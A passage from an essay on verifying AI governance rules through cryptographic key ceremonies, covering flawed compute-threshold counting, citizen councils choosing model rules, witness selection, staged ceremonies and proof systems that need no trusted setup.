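A ceremony can also succeed while the key enforces a bad rule. The United States once required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the agency adopts this threshold but its software counts each training run separately. A developer could train a model in two consecutive runs of 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations each and report nothing. Every hash and signature would be correct, even though the total was 1.8 × 10²⁶.

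Publishing the rule next to the code would give critics a month to notice the gap, but it wouldn't give them a say in the rule. An agency would need a separate political process for that. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of randomly selected citizens who would choose a small set of "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Companies would have to adopt one of them to win US federal contracts. Such a council could decide the rules, and the key holders could then check that the software matched them. The two bodies should have different members, so that the key holders don't use their signatures to make policy.

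Some political limits could in theory be built into the chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss rules about future rules, such as a ban on updates that disadvantage a particular country, but they think such rules would be hard to express precisely enough for a processor. Humans would have to interpret them, and would disagree about what they mean.

### Chosen witnesses and staged events

Whoever chooses the witnesses can choose friendly ones. Apple hires its own auditors, and IANA selects the community representatives who attend its ceremonies. In the example, each government chooses its own holders, so no single government can choose them all, and the lottery adds someone whom no government picked. This only moves the dispute to when the founders decide who gets a seat. The developers' critics may object to giving them even one of the nine seats, while the developers may want more.

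Smaller countries would have particular reason to object. Aarne and Petrie suggest that these countries could act together as a single approver, which would give them some influence without making agreement impossible. An agency could also let uninvited people attend and build the software for themselves. Open access makes a bad choice of official witnesses easier to expose, though it leaves the power to choose them in place.

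A government could stage the whole ceremony. Russian officials split the key to Moscow's online vote in public, but the authorities still controlled the records that would have shown whether anyone had tampered with the votes. If one government appointed all nine holders, it could control them too.

Rival governments would not have to rely on the broadcast, because they would make their own keys, build the software on their own computers and keep their own copies of the log. To deceive them, a government would have to interfere with equipment it didn't control, which a faked video would not help it do. These safeguards work for an agreement between rivals, but much less well for a national regulator that oversees companies in its own country. Opposition parties and foreign laboratories could hold some of the regulator's keys, if the government allowed it. If it did not, a public ceremony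 might do harm by making a system the government controls look independent.

### Using proofs that need no ceremony

The simplest objection to a setup ceremony is that an agency can avoid one by choosing a proof system that needs no secret. For the proofs themselves, this is usually right. An AI regulator might check far fewer proofs than a blockchain does, so it could accept longer proofs and slower checks. Developers could also change their models without organising another setup. Only a system with a huge number of proofs to check, perhaps on users' phones, would have a good reason to accept the extra risk of relying on a secret.

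There would still be a case for the other ceremonies. A proof that needs no trusted setup could show that an approved model had given a particular answer, but it could not rule out an unapproved model running on the next rack. Inspectors would still have to trace the cables, and someone would still have to specify whose signatures the chips should accept.
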